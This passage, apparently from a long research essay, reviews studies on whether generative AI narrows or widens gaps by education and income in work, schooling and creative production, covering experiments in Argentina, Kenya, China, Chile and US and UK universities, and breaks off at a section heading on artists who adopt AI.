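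They used education as their measure of status and gave several reasons it should matter. Educated people read more easily, already know more about the subject, discuss it with more people and choose to follow science news more often. Newspapers, which carried most of it at the time, also catered to educated readers.

Tichenor and colleagues drew some of their evidence from national polls asking Americans whether people would reach the moon. Among the college-educated, the share who expected it rose from under 20 percent in 1949 to over 80 percent in 1965. Among people with only a grade-school education, it had reached 38 percent by then. As with AI adoption, a widening gap in percentage points doesn't prove a lasting divide. They had little doubt that the 1969 landing convinced most of the rest, but they worried that newspapers usually drop a subject before everyone has caught up.

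They also studied the effect of losing local news, using data from a 1959 newspaper strike. After a week without the local papers, college-educated residents answered 4.5 of 11 questions on current events correctly, and residents with a high-school education answered 4.1. In a nearby community that still had its newspaper, the scores were 5.5 and 4.4. The gap was less than half as wide in the community on strike, but both groups there knew less. This is weak evidence because the two communities differed in other ways and nobody had tested the residents before the strike.

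Lind and Boomgaarden's *What we do and don't know* combined studies published between 1966 and 2018 and found support for the hypothesis's central claim, although television tended to maintain gaps rather than widen them.

Americans from richer neighbourhoods were more likely to take free online courses from Harvard and MIT. *Democratizing Education?* (Hansen and Reich, 2015) examined 68 of these courses, offered between 2012 and 2014, and compared the neighbourhoods of 164,198 American participants with the rest of the country. The participants' neighbourhoods had an average median household income of $69,641, about $12,000 above the national figure. For participants aged 13 to 17, the difference was about $23,000. Each additional $20,000 of neighbourhood income was associated with 27 percent higher odds of taking part.

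Among adults who started a course, background made only a modest difference to whether they finished. It mattered more among teenagers, where those with a college-educated parent had about 1.75 times the odds of earning a certificate as those without one. If 5 percent of teenagers without a college-educated parent earned a certificate, for example, about 8 percent of those with one would. The courses were free, so price can't explain these differences. Most of the divide came from who signed up.

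In *Scaling the Digital Divide*, Vigdor, Ladd and Martinez (2014) asked whether governments could reduce the gap between rich and poor students by giving away home computers. They compared the same North Carolina public school students' test scores with and without a computer at home, which avoids comparing families who buy computers with families who don't. They also used differences in when high-speed internet reached each postal area. Maths and reading scores fell slightly once students had the technology at home, and they stayed lower. They concluded that giving the technology to everyone would widen the gaps in test scores.

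A parent with time and knowledge can influence whether a computer helps a child study or keeps the child from studying. Schools can also influence how students use computers. Hansen and Reich cite American surveys from 1996 and 2011 in which students at affluent schools were more likely to use computers for simulations, while students at poorer schools were more likely to use them for repetitive exercises.

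These cases suggest that making something free tends to help people most when they already have the time, skill and support to use it. People who lack any of these still face obstacles once the price is gone, so they benefit less.

There are exceptions. Hansen and Reich point to research that found *Sesame Street*, the American children's television programme, had narrowed a gap in readiness for school, although earlier research had found that better-off children watched it more and learned at least as much from it. *Knowledge gap effects in a health information campaign* found that education predicted what residents knew about heart health before a local campaign but not afterwards, when age and fear of a heart attack predicted it instead. A free good may narrow a gap if it demands little from its users, or if people with less education have a strong reason to pay attention.

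Generative AI might be another exception, because it can supply some of the missing complements itself. An online course in business writing helps only people who study it, but a chatbot can write a business letter for someone who never learned how.

### What happened when workers got AI

Most early studies of AI at work supported this hope. *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (Cruces, Fernández Meijide and colleagues, 2026) reviews four well-known ones, by Noy and Zhang, Dell'Acqua and colleagues, Brynjolfsson and colleagues, and Cui and colleagues. The table gives some results in standard deviations, a measure of how widely scores vary. If scores follow a bell curve, an average person who improves by one standard deviation overtakes about a third of the group.

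| Study | Workers | Average effect of AI | Who gained most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noy and Zhang | 444 college-educated professionals | Quality up 0.45 standard deviations, in less time | People who did worse without AI |
| Dell'Acqua and colleagues | 758 management consultants | 12% more tasks, done 25% faster | The weaker half, up 43%, against 17% for the stronger half |
| Brynjolfsson and colleagues | 5,172 customer-support agents | 15% more problems solved per hour | Novices and less skilled agents, up 30 to 34% |
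| Cui and colleagues | 4,867 software developers | 26% more tasks completed | Less experienced developers |

The gap very probably narrowed here, although a larger percentage gain doesn't always narrow a gap. Among the consultants, the weaker half's 43 percent gain was larger in absolute terms than the stronger half's 17 percent gain unless the stronger half started out more than 2.5 times as good, which would be an enormous difference between people hired by the same firm. The most experienced support agents barely gained, so the novices clearly narrowed the gap with them.

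These studies tested early tools, and later evidence is more mixed. Daniotti and colleagues (2026) used data on more than 160,000 software developers and found that the productivity gains were concentrated among experienced ones. Cui and colleagues found the opposite in the same occupation. Their experiments make it easier to separate the effect of AI from other differences between developers, but Daniotti and colleagues covered far more people.

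The early studies also looked at workers whom companies had already selected, a limitation that better tools don't remove. Even a weak consultant at a leading firm is a well-educated person who passed several interviews. AI can narrow the gap between that consultant and a stronger colleague without helping someone who never finished university compete with either of them.

### A test across education levels

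Cruces and colleagues designed an experiment to avoid this problem. In late 2025, they recruited 1,174 Argentine adults aged 25 to 45 through survey companies rather than employers. The lower-education group had finished high school and either hadn't started a further degree or had completed less than half of one. The higher-education group had completed more than half.

Participants received an email from an imaginary boss about a problem in a business, such as a cafeteria or a food delivery service. They had to study a short report with a figure and a table, work out what had gone wrong and reply with a solution. They could earn up to about $18 in gift cards. Some participants, chosen at random, got a short tutorial and an assistant based on OpenAI's GPT-4.1, with the report already loaded. Afterwards, everyone answered questions about the problem without AI.

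The scores in the table are in standard deviations above the average of the lower-education group without AI, so that group scores zero.

| Result | Lower education | Higher education | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task score without AI | 0 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| Task score with AI | 1.24 | 1.38 | 0.14 |
| Found the cause without AI | 50% | 65% | 15 points |
| Found the cause with AI | 84% | 88% | 4 points |
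| Later questions, after working without AI | 0 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Later questions, after working with AI | 0.17 | 0.37 | 0.20 |

AI closed about three-quarters of the gap in task scores between people with more and less education. Both groups did much better with it, whereas in the newspaper strike the gap shrank at one group's expense. Less educated people with AI also scored well above more educated people without it.

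Most of the difference returned when people no longer had the assistant. The gap on the later questions was somewhat smaller among people who had used AI, but that could be chance. There was no sign that using AI had made either group worse at explaining the problem. In the August 2026 version of the paper, Cruces and colleagues conclude that education still affects how people perform without AI and how well they use it.

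The recorded chats help explain why the scores came so close together. Among people who used the assistant, 70 percent of the lower-education group and 60 percent of the higher-education group pasted its text into their answer in full. Two people who hand in the same model's work will get similar scores whatever their schooling. Such help is still a gain for someone who needs a good letter to a supplier or a landlord. It is less clear that an employer would pay more for work produced this way, and Cruces and colleagues don't treat their results as a forecast of wages.

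The more educated users gave the assistant more detailed instructions about how to reason and more often worked through the problem in planned steps. The two groups sent about the same number of messages, around three each. Measures of how people used the assistant accounted for about half the variation in scores among its users, although this doesn't prove that better prompting caused better scores.

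The sample also excluded people without a personal computer, and 35 percent of those who met the criteria never finished. People without a computer, or with little patience for written tasks, might have gained less from AI. But a few participants in the group without AI seem to have used it anyway, which would make the measured benefit of AI smaller than the real one.

### Stronger businesses gained in Kenya

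An experiment with small business owners in Kenya produced a very different result. In *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance*, Otis, Clarke and colleagues (2024) gave about half of 640 entrepreneurs free, unlimited use of an AI adviser on WhatsApp. The adviser ran on OpenAI's GPT-4, with instructions about the kinds of businesses it would advise. The other entrepreneurs received a standard business guide. The businesses ranged from poultry farms to internet cafés, and most owners made a monthly profit of $15 to $340.

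The researchers then tracked revenue and profit for two months and could not detect an average effect. But *The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance*, the published version, reports that the adviser made businesses that had been performing below the median do nearly 10 percent worse, while those above it may have done over 15 percent better. The loss among the weaker businesses is more certain. The 2024 paper's estimate for the stronger ones was compatible with no gain, although the difference between the groups was unlikely to be due to chance.

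For example, one owner might make a monthly profit of $30 and another $200. If the first owner's profit falls 10 percent and the second's rises 15 percent, they will make $27 and $230, and the gap between them will grow from $170 to $203.

The weaker group used the adviser no less than the stronger group. In each group, more than four in five owners asked it at least one question, and the two groups asked about similar subjects. Otis and colleagues trained a computer model to guess which group an owner belonged to, and it did no better than chance with either the owners' questions or the adviser's answers.

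The average owner received about 24 suggestions, and weaker and stronger performers differed in which ones they followed. Weaker performers with the adviser were more likely than those without it to mention advertising or cutting prices. Both are common advice, but an owner who cuts prices by 10 percent has to sell 11 percent more to keep the same revenue. Stronger performers more often described changes that suited their own business. One found other ways to get electricity during power cuts, and another began renting out gaming accessories in an internet café.

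The researchers looked for this explanation only after seeing the results, so it is less certain than the results themselves. Money could also have played a part, since an owner without savings may have to choose the price cut over a good but expensive idea. Under either explanation, the same advice was worth more to people who had the other resources needed to use it well.

### When does the user have to judge?

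Selection by employers can't be the main reason most early studies found that AI narrowed gaps. Cruces and colleagues recruited people outside firms, with a wide range of education, and AI still narrowed the gap.

The difference between the tasks explains more. In Argentina, the assistant had the report, which contained everything needed for a good answer, so participants could usually do well by pasting the assistant's reply. In Kenya, no document contained the answer. The adviser's only information about the shop, its customers and the competitor across the street was what the owner typed. The owner had to choose among the adviser's suggestions, and a bad choice cost money.

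Otis and colleagues similarly point out that earlier experiments used narrow tasks on which AI's suggestions were either mostly good or mostly bad, so users rarely had to pick the few good ones from a long list.

Employers also make some of these judgments for their staff. A support agent doesn't decide which customers the company should serve, and a manager may catch a bad answer. Someone who runs a business alone has no such protection. This may partly explain why AI helped novice employees but hurt weaker entrepreneurs, although no study here tested it directly.

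The ability to judge AI's answers is distinct from formal education. *Generative AI and the Productivity Divide* (Anand and Idan, 2026) describes an experiment in which people taught themselves a technical subject with either a language model or traditional materials. The model helped on average. Skill at getting useful answers out of the model, filtering them and checking them predicted who gained, while university grades and prior knowledge did not. People with little of this skill gained little or even did worse.

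Anand and Idan's results are hopeful in one respect, because skill with AI may be easier to acquire than a degree. The researchers also gave participants conceptual maps, which are diagrams of how a subject's ideas fit together, and these maps reduced the differences in performance. So people may not need excellent judgment if someone gives them a good structure to work within.

More capable models could again change who gains. GPT-4 dates from 2023, and a current model might prompt the Kenyan owner for details of costs and competitors before recommending a price cut. If so, judging the advice would take less skill, and weaker businesses might gain. But in a theoretical model by Benzell and Myers (2026), which Cruces and colleagues use to interpret the mixed findings, inequality can rise or fall as AI improves, depending partly on whether workers who are good at one task are also good at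 others. Suppose AI takes over the writing in a job and leaves the negotiating to people. Poor writers who negotiate well would catch up, but if the best writers are also the best negotiators, they would stay ahead.

### How adoption can cancel out a larger gain

These experiments measure what people gain once they have the tool. A whole group's gain also depends on how many of its members use AI, and how much:

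gain per member of a group = share using AI × amount of use per user × gain per use

This simple formula shows how far differences in adoption can outweigh the benefits of each use. In early 2026, AI use was 1.79 times as high in the Global North as in the Global South. If users in both regions use AI equally often, the South would have to gain 1.79 times as much per use for the average gain per person to be the same. Equal average gains would leave the existing gap unchanged, so the South would have to gain even more per use to narrow it.

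In the Argentine experiment, access to AI raised the lower-education group's score by 1.24 standard deviations, 1.49 times the higher-education group's gain of 0.83. Whether that is enough to narrow the gap between the groups depends on how many people in each group adopt AI. The next table combines these gains with two adoption gaps, again assuming that users in both groups use AI the same amount. It uses each experimental gain as the gain per user, which is only roughly right because not everyone with access used the assistant.

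| Adoption gap | Less-connected group | More-connected group | Who gains more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants in Argentina who had used AI before | 68% × 1.24 = 0.84 | 77% × 0.83 = 0.64 | The less-connected group |
| Global South and Global North, early 2026 | 15.4% × 1.24 = 0.19 | 27.5% × 0.83 = 0.23 | The more-connected group |

AI narrows the divide when the adoption gap is as small as it was among the Argentine participants, but the same gains per user widen it when the gap is as large as the one between the world's regions. The second row is only an illustration, since nobody has shown that gains differ between North and South as they did between two education groups in Argentina. The first row probably overstates how much AI would narrow the divide in Argentina as a whole, because everyone in the sample had a computer and answered surveys online.

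How much each person uses AI can matter even more than the share of people who use it. The 23-fold difference in Claude use between Singapore and Nigeria reflects both, and no experiment has found a difference in gain per use nearly that large. But the formula probably exaggerates the effect of heavy use. People are likely to use AI first where it helps them most, so a person's thousandth question is usually worth less than their tenth.

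The formula also shows why wider adoption isn't always an improvement. If the gain per use is negative, as it seems to have been for owners of the weaker businesses in Kenya, getting more of them to use the same adviser would increase their losses.

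## Does access to AI narrow or widen gaps in education?

Schoolwork is meant to teach students, so handing in a better essay doesn't always benefit them. AI can explain a subject to a student who has no tutor, but it can also write the essay and leave the student knowing no more. Students with a good model could therefore get better marks than their classmates while learning less.

### Nearly every student uses AI, in different ways

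*Student Generative AI Survey 2026* (Stephenson and Armstrong, 2026) surveyed 1,054 full-time UK undergraduates for the Higher Education Policy Institute, a think tank. In December 2025, 95 percent of respondents used AI in some way, up from 66 percent in the 2024 survey, and 94 percent used it for assessed work.

Family background still makes a difference. Among students from professional and managerial households, 59 percent used AI to generate text, compared with 51 percent of those from households whose main earner did manual work or was unemployed. About 20 percent of the first group and 13 percent of the second used it to write code, and the shares were about the same for analysing data. Cost explains at most part of this gap, because ChatGPT has a free version. When asked what put them off AI, 17 percent of the students surveyed said the tools were too expensive, while 42 percent said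 they feared being accused of cheating.

Many students also lack help learning to use AI. While 68 percent thought AI skills were essential today, only 48 percent said their teachers were helping them develop those skills for their careers. A third had not used generative AI at school before university.

Wonkhe's *Disadvantage is a predictor of AI use* (2026) reports larger differences in what students use AI for, based on a separate survey of 1,055 UK students at 52 institutions. Students eligible for means-tested funding were nine percentage points less likely than others to use AI on assessed work. Of these eligible students, 17 percent used it to understand concepts or course materials, compared with 32 percent of better-off students. Eligible students who did use AI mostly used it to plan, structure and produce work.

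The poorer students were also less worried about falling behind. Among those eligible for funding, 45 percent thought that not using AI put students at a disadvantage, compared with 62 percent of the rest. Jim Dickinson, who wrote the analysis, considers two explanations. Poorer students may be more cautious because a misconduct charge does more damage to someone who can't afford to repeat a year, or they may care less about AI. He leans towards the second, but students from lower-occupation backgrounds were nearly twice as likely as those from professional families to consider the risk of detection, which supports the first.

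American surveys don't show the same pattern. St. Olaf, a small Minnesota college, found in its *2026 Generative AI Use and Perceptions Student Survey* (2026) that first-generation students were among the groups more likely to use AI often. Gallup's *AI Is Routine for College Students, Despite Campus Limits* found similar rates of use among students pursuing two-year and four-year degrees. It found a clearer gap between men and women, with 27 percent of men and 17 percent of women using AI for coursework every day.

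### Some schools have a plan and others don't

The share of US school principals who said that teachers at their school used generative AI rose from about 20 percent in June 2023 to 90 percent two years later. Chicago Booth Review's *AI Inequity Is Developing in Schools* describes a survey of about 1,200 principals by the economists Christopher Campos and John Singleton on how schools had prepared. In the winter of 2025–26, 58 percent of the principals had no written AI policy.

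Campos and Singleton combined seven measures, including written policies and teacher training, into one index. Schools with more disadvantaged students scored lower, whether the researchers measured disadvantage by free or reduced-price lunches, test scores or neighbourhood income.

But private schools and charter schools (publicly funded but independently run) also scored lower than ordinary public schools, so a lack of money can't be the only cause. District size explained about a third of the gap between advantaged and disadvantaged schools. A large district can write one policy and organise training for all its schools, while a small one does the same work for only a few.

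The researchers wrote to more than 70,000 schools, and fewer than 2 percent replied. They weighted the answers to represent the whole country and varied the payment at random to check whether eager principals answered differently from reluctant ones. Even if the gap in preparation is real, the survey didn't test whether students at better-prepared schools learned more.

### Who pays for a better model?

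At Middlebury, a selective college in Vermont, 11.4 percent of students who used AI paid for it, according to *Generative AI in Higher Education* (2025). Men and Asian students were more likely to pay than others. At Harvard, 29.7 percent of AI users paid in 2024. Forty percent of Harvard students without financial aid had a paid subscription, compared with 20 percent of those with aid.

A better AI model can raise a student's final mark if coursework counts towards it. *AI Can Do Your Homework. Now What?* (2026), a report on a workshop of computing teachers, points out that grades may therefore partly reflect what students can afford. Some teachers now ask students to document how they worked, but a better model can also make that record more convincing. Students who avoid AI for ethical or privacy reasons face the same disadvantage as those who can't pay.

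It is much less clear that a better model helps students learn more. No published trial appears to have given some students a free model and others a premium one, then tested both groups without AI. Two small studies come closest.

Manikonda, Si and colleagues (2026), in *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Student Learning*, surveyed 118 students on AI-related courses at Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute, an American university. Students with premium access were more likely to say that AI saved them time and improved their work. The largest difference was in completing tasks beyond their own expertise, which is useful but may involve no learning. Those with premium access were not significantly more likely to report remembering more of the course. The results are self-reported, and students who already got the most from AI may have been the most willing to pay for premium access.

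*FairTutor* (Xu, 2026) compared how GPT-5 and Qwen3-8B, an open-weight model small enough for an ordinary laptop, answered 50 invented student questions. On a five-point scale, GPT-5 scored 5.00 for correctness and Qwen3-8B scored 4.68. The gap was much larger for guiding a student towards an answer step by step, where GPT-5 scored 4.64 and Qwen3-8B scored 3.64. GPT-5 graded both sets of answers, including its own, but it still scored higher when another model graded them.

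Cheap models may therefore be weakest at the part of tutoring that makes students think. This is only a plausible guess until someone tests it with real students. Qwen3-8B is also weaker than many models that people can now use for free.

### What students know a week later

In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, Contractor and Reyes (2026) gave 211 Middlebury students up to 35 minutes to learn about an unfamiliar subject, such as gene editing, and write an essay on it. About half, chosen at random, could use AI and had ChatGPT open. Everyone then took a test without AI. About a week later, nearly all came back for another test and essay, again without AI.

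On the first test, students without AI got 56.3 percent of the questions right, and those who had been allowed to use it scored 7.2 percentage points higher. This difference of 0.28 standard deviations would move an average student ahead of about 61 percent of the group without AI. A week later, the advantage was 3.9 points, or 0.21 standard deviations. If AI had no effect, chance would produce a difference at least that large about 7 percent of the time.

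Cheating may explain part of the immediate gain, because students in the AI group broke the rules of the first test more often. Contractor and Reyes estimate that cheating accounts for about a fifth of the gain. Nobody broke the rules on the second test.

They also grouped the students who had used AI by the content of their chat logs. The next table gives the difference between each group and the students who had no AI, in standard deviations.

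| Main use of AI | Share of AI users | Essay written with AI | Test a week later | Essay a week later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explaining the subject | 61% | +0.09 | +0.24 | +0.23 |
| Both | 27% | +0.89 | +0.28 | +0.25 |
| Doing the work | 9% | +1.50 | −0.24 | −0.14 |

Students who had AI do the work handed in by far the best essays but showed no benefit a week later. However, the last row represents only six or seven people. The students also chose how to use AI, so those who delegated the essay may already have been less interested in the subject.

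Students judged the benefit of AI poorly unless they had just used it. Those without AI guessed that it would have raised their score on the second test by 25.5 points, more than six times the actual effect. Those who had been allowed to use it guessed 3.0 points, which was close. This is a reason to be cautious about surveys that ask students whether AI helps them learn. In the survey that Wonkhe analysed, 66 percent of students from private and selective state schools said it did, compared with 34 percent of those from other state schools and further education colleges. That gap may partly reflect different expectations of AI.

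### Better homework and worse exams in China

Strömberg, Lei and Wu (2026), in *The Generative AI Learning Penalty*, studied AI use outside the laboratory, using 30 months of school records for 26,811 students in grades 7 to 12. The students lived in a county in central China where GDP per person is slightly below $6,000. By June 2025, around 80 percent of them used AI. The researchers compared the change in students' results after they started using AI with the change among students who never used it.

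| Outcome | Change after starting to use AI |
|---|---|
| Homework scores | Up 18% |
| Time per homework assignment | Down 30%, from 64 to 45 minutes |
| Monthly closed-book exams | Down 20% within six months |
| College entrance exam | Down 18% after about two years |
| High-school entrance exam | Down 24% after about two years |

About 81 percent of the AI users seemed to have AI do their homework. They finished it faster than the fastest non-users and got high marks for it, but did badly in exams. AI users who spent as long on homework as non-users had exam scores similar to theirs.

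Monthly exam scores fell by 1.4 standard deviations. The figure is so large partly because averaging several subjects makes students' scores more alike, which shrinks the standard deviation. Measured against the spread within a single subject, the loss is about half as large. Even that is many times the typical effect of an educational programme, which is about 0.1 standard deviations in the randomised trials that Contractor and Reyes cite.

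Some of the loss may have another cause, because students were not assigned to use AI at random. A teenager might start using it just as he loses interest in school, and the estimated effect of AI would then include a decline that would have happened anyway. Students also reported their own start dates, though their teachers told them to check the registration dates in their apps.

A randomised experiment makes the direction of the result more believable. Bastani and colleagues (2025) gave Turkish high-school students an AI tutor that could answer maths problems directly. These students did better in practice than students without the tutor, but 17 percent worse on a closed-book exam shortly afterwards.

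The loss in China after five months of AI use seems to be shrinking. It was around 25 percent in early 2023 and 16 percent by June 2025, so students or their teachers may be learning to use AI better.

### Why the results conflict

The Chinese and American studies both found that AI improved the work students did with its help. Their results differ on what students could do alone, which is what matters for learning.

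Time is probably one reason. At Middlebury, both groups spent nearly all of their 35 minutes on the task, and those with AI used more of that time for reading and searching. Students at home can stop when the homework is done. If a student cuts her homework from 64 minutes to 45, she has to learn 42 percent more per minute to learn the same amount. Contractor and Reyes warn that their results don't imply that wider AI use will raise learning overall, because students ordinarily often use AI to save time.

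Students' purpose in using AI also matters. The Middlebury students knew they would be tested within the hour, and more correct answers gave them a better chance of winning $100. A Chinese student doing homework on a Saturday may not face an exam for weeks or years.

The Chinese result therefore suggests that closed-book exams may not stop students from outsourcing their work. These students already had monthly exams, and entrance exams would decide which high school or college they could attend, yet most of those who used AI seem to have outsourced their homework.

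### Access or guidance?

If the way students use AI matters so much, telling them how to use it might help. *Guidance Over Adoption* (Gallegos, 2026) tested this in an econometrics course at a selective university in Chile. Gallegos built a course assistant in ChatGPT from ten semesters of notes, problem sets and exams, and students could use it with a free account.

Before the midterm, he sent a randomly chosen third of the students three messages encouraging them to use the assistant. Use rose by 11 percentage points, but midterm results didn't improve. Before the final exam, he sent about half of the students three emails on how to study with it. The emails suggested asking the assistant for step-by-step reasoning, practice questions and feedback, and checking the answers. In that group, final-exam scores rose by 0.21 standard deviations, and the chance of passing rose by 12 percentage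 points.

Gallegos concludes that guidance matters more than adoption. The second trial supports the value of guidance, but the first is weak evidence that access doesn't help. In the first trial, every student could already open the assistant, and the messages led only about one in nine to start using it. If the assistant had raised those students' scores by 0.3 standard deviations, the average for the whole group would have risen by only 0.03, too little for a trial with 303 students to detect.

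The size of the guidance effect is also a little puzzling. The emails raised the share of students who used the assistant like a tutor by only 10 percentage points. If that were the only way the emails helped, each of those additional students would have had to gain about 2 standard deviations. The emails probably improved studying in other ways too, or the true effect is smaller than the estimate.

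Contractor and Reyes found six experiments, including this one, in which researchers steered students towards learning with the same AI tool. Steering raised later test scores in four of them, by 0.13 to 0.78 standard deviations. In the other two, students used AI differently or had a more structured tutor, but didn't score clearly higher.

Anand and Idan's experiment, which found that skill with AI mattered more than grades, also suggests that structure helps. They asked 179 students at Texas A&M University to spend at least three hours a day for three days learning how language models work. One group could use only the free version of ChatGPT, and the other could use anything except language models. The ChatGPT group earned 56 percent of the points on the final test and the other group earned 48 percent, a difference of about a third of a standard deviation. But 20 people dropped out of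 the group without ChatGPT and only 9 dropped out of the ChatGPT group, which makes the comparison less reliable.

Beginners who had ChatGPT and a map of the topics to study scored 45 percent, compared with 38 percent for those who had ChatGPT alone. An extra hour of study each day made no difference. The map seemed to help people with little AI skill the most, though the evidence for this was weak. The paper is also unclear about how it measured AI skill, since it lists it among the things students rated for themselves but later says they did not rate it.

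### Did weaker or poorer students gain more?

Few of these studies were designed to answer this question, and their results point in different directions.

| Study | Who gained or lost more | Effect on the gap |
|---|---|---|
| Contractor and Reyes, July version | Students with higher grades and admission-test scores tended to gain more | Wider |
| Anand and Idan | No difference by grades or prior knowledge | None |
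| Strömberg and colleagues | High achievers, boys and younger students lost more | Narrower between strong and weak students, because the strong lost more |

In the July 2026 version of the Middlebury paper, Contractor and Reyes wrote that AI might widen learning gaps. Their October revision doesn't repeat this among its main findings. Each quarter of the group had only about 50 students, so estimates of the differences between quarters are uncertain.

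In China, as in the newspaper strike, the gap narrowed, but no one was better off. High achievers may have lost more because they had been learning more from their homework.

None of the three studies breaks down its main result by family income. The Chilean trial also provides little evidence about poor students, since about three-quarters of its participants had attended private high schools. The best clue is the UK survey, in which poorer students used AI less for assessed work but were also less likely to use it to understand the subject. Using it less may protect their learning, but they may lose marks if their classmates hand in better coursework. Poorer students who use it may be at greater risk of learning less.

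An early trial with GPT-4 gave some hope that AI would help students in poor countries. In *The GPT Surprise*, Nie, Chandak and colleagues studied 5,831 students from 146 countries in a free online coding course. They offered a random 60 percent a chat tool designed not to give away solutions, but only 14 percent of those students used it before an optional exam. Among students offered the tool, 44.1 percent took the exam, compared with 48.4 percent of the others. Nie and colleagues estimate that the tool raised users' exam scores by 6.8 percentage points, although the students who chose to use it may also have been more motivated.

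In the least developed countries, the effect on participation went the other way. There, 42.3 percent of students offered GPT-4 took the exam, compared with 27.5 percent of those without it. But this result rests on 180 students and wasn't statistically significant after the researchers adjusted for the number of comparisons they made. The difference amounts to about 16 extra students taking the exam. Only 16 of the students offered GPT-4 used it, so the tool could explain the whole rise only if nearly all of them took the exam because of it.

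Trials in poorer countries have since tested AI with more supervision. In a World Bank trial in Nigeria, De Simone and colleagues (2025) had teachers guide students through sessions with Microsoft Copilot in after-school English classes. Gallegos cites this trial, along with work in Turkey and India, as evidence that AI can improve learning when someone guides its use. Programmes like the Nigerian one combine a chatbot, a teacher and extra lessons, so a school that can afford only the chatbot shouldn't expect the same results.

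### What schools and universities are doing

Universities are increasingly providing AI tools to their students. In the UK surveys, the share of students who said their institution provided such tools rose from 9 percent in 2024 to 23 percent in 2025 and 38 percent in 2026. Stephenson and Armstrong caution that some students who named ChatGPT may have meant only that they were allowed to use the free version.

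A campus licence can remove the difference between students who can pay and those who can't. The University of Colorado Boulder, for example, offers ChatGPT Edu, which gives individuals free access to advanced models, without ads and with stronger privacy, according to the university's *ChatGPT Edu and Public ChatGPT Feature Comparison*. At Rensselaer, Manikonda and colleagues found no significant differences between students who paid for premium access themselves and those who got it from someone else. That is mildly encouraging for licences, though the sample was small.

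A university with 20,000 students would pay $4.8 million a year to buy every student an AI subscription at the ordinary price of $20 a month. Universities presumably negotiate lower prices, but they may still pay for many students who hardly use the service. At St. Olaf, 28 percent of students had not used generative AI during the school year.

Paying by the token could cost much less. A short question to Kimi K3.1 Pro costs 1.4 cents through Moonshot, so if each of the 20,000 students asked five a day, the bill would be about $500,000 a year. The university would also need staff to run the service, and a few students using agents could quickly raise the bill.

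A university could save more by using a cheap model for most questions. In Xu's system, a small model writes a first answer, checks it and passes the question to GPT-5 if the answer still isn't good enough. GPT-5 handled 18 percent of the test questions. The system closed about three-quarters of the quality gap between the small model and GPT-5, at 28 percent of the cost of using GPT-5 for everything. The 28 percent figure leaves out the cost of checking the answers, so the real saving would be smaller.

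*AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025) reports on a trial in UK classrooms in which human tutors supervised LearnLM, a Google model built for teaching, on a maths platform. Students corrected their misconceptions just as well as they did with human tutors alone. The tutors said that supervising the model made their work more efficient, but a school that copied this would still have to pay them. Students also switched between AI and human help from one session to the next, so the trial couldn't measure the effect of using AI for months.

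Human feedback may matter most for beginners. Stephenson and Armstrong describe a study in which medical students diagnosed virtual patients with or without an AI tool. Students who had both AI and feedback from lecturers did best, while those who had AI but no feedback scored lowest and were the most confident.

Other institutions concentrate on training. Aston University in Birmingham gives all staff access to an introductory AI course and includes AI in a set of skills that students must pass. Each degree programme adapts the material to its subject. The published account includes no information on whether students learned more. OpenAI reports a randomised test in which students who got both ChatGPT and a critical-thinking exercise improved on more measures than those who got only one. OpenAI sells ChatGPT to universities, so independent researchers should repeat the test.

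Gallegos's three emails are the cheapest intervention here with a measured effect on exam results. A university that can't afford licences could send similar advice to students who use free accounts. Schools with younger students would probably need teachers to give that advice in class, and many teachers have had no training themselves. Campos and Singleton's results suggest that helping individual principals or loosening their budgets won't close that gap. Small districts and independent schools may have to share the work of writing policies and training teachers, as large districts already do.

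## Who gains and who loses in creative work?

In creative work, people mostly pay for the finished piece, whereas at school what a student learns from writing an essay matters more than the essay itself. A tool that improves a story or a picture can therefore be worth money even to someone who learns nothing from using it, but it can also mean that someone else loses a commission.

In creative work, generative AI affects people who couldn't make such work before, professionals who use the tools, and professionals whose work the tools replace or were trained on. Many people belong to more than one of these groups. For *Using the Tool That Replaces You*, Hasan (2026) interviewed 30 Bangladeshi freelancers in design, software, marketing and writing. Twenty-one used generative AI in their own work, and 13 of those also said it was replacing freelancers.

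### What beginners can now make

Doshi and Hauser (2024), in *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity*, asked people to write very short stories and offered some of them ideas from GPT-4. 600 readers rated 293 of the stories. Writers who could see up to five AI ideas scored about 8 percent higher for novelty than those offered none. People who had scored low on a creativity test beforehand gained most, as the weakest performers did in the early workplace studies. But the stories written with AI ideas were more alike, so readers got less variety.

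Newer models haven't removed this problem. In *What Is the Role for Humans in Creative Writing?* (2026), people or models wrote stories and then revised them several times. Readers rated the AI stories higher, but the human stories scored 0.53 on a measure of diversity and the AI stories 0.19. Two separate series of AI revisions arrived at the same plot, about a researcher who treats a conscious AI as compensation for losing his daughter.

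Beginners also seem to like these tools more than experienced writers do. When 25 creative workers tried an AI storytelling tool called *Fabula* (2026), self-described novices and people from the film industry gave it the highest scores. Experienced writers disagreed on whether it surprised them or gave them a sense of pride or ownership.

Training in art still helps people make images with AI. In *Expertise Elevates AI Usage*, Eisenmann, Karjus and colleagues (2025) gave 50 professional artists and 49 other people the same image generator. Using only written prompts, the participants tried to copy a picture and then to make something as different from it as possible. The artists did better at both tasks. But when GPT-4o wrote the prompts, it copied about as well as the artists and slightly outperformed their average on the creative task, although it never beat the best participants. A beginner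 who lets a chatbot write the prompts may therefore get much closer to an artist's results. The researchers measured only how similar the pictures were, not whether anyone would want to buy them.

Making something is also much easier than selling it. Reimers and Waldfogel (2026), in *AI and the Quantity and Quality of Creative Products*, found that the number of new e-books on Amazon nearly tripled between 2022 and late 2025. They measured quality by the number of reader ratings, which reflects popularity. By that measure, authors who first published after ChatGPT's release mostly produced low-quality books. In a later version of the paper, Reimers and Waldfogel attribute most of the quality gap between AI and human books to differences between the authors who write them, rather than to AI making a good author's work worse.

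The available figures for music cover uploads rather than earnings. PulseAugur's *AI-generated content floods Amazon e-books and music platforms* reports that the streaming service Deezer receives about 75,000 AI-generated songs a day, 44 percent of all uploads. Uploading a song costs very little, so we can't infer from these figures whether anyone listens to the songs.

Many beginners don't want to sell anything. Someone who illustrates a story for her daughter gains even if nobody would buy the picture.

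### Artists and writers who adopt AI

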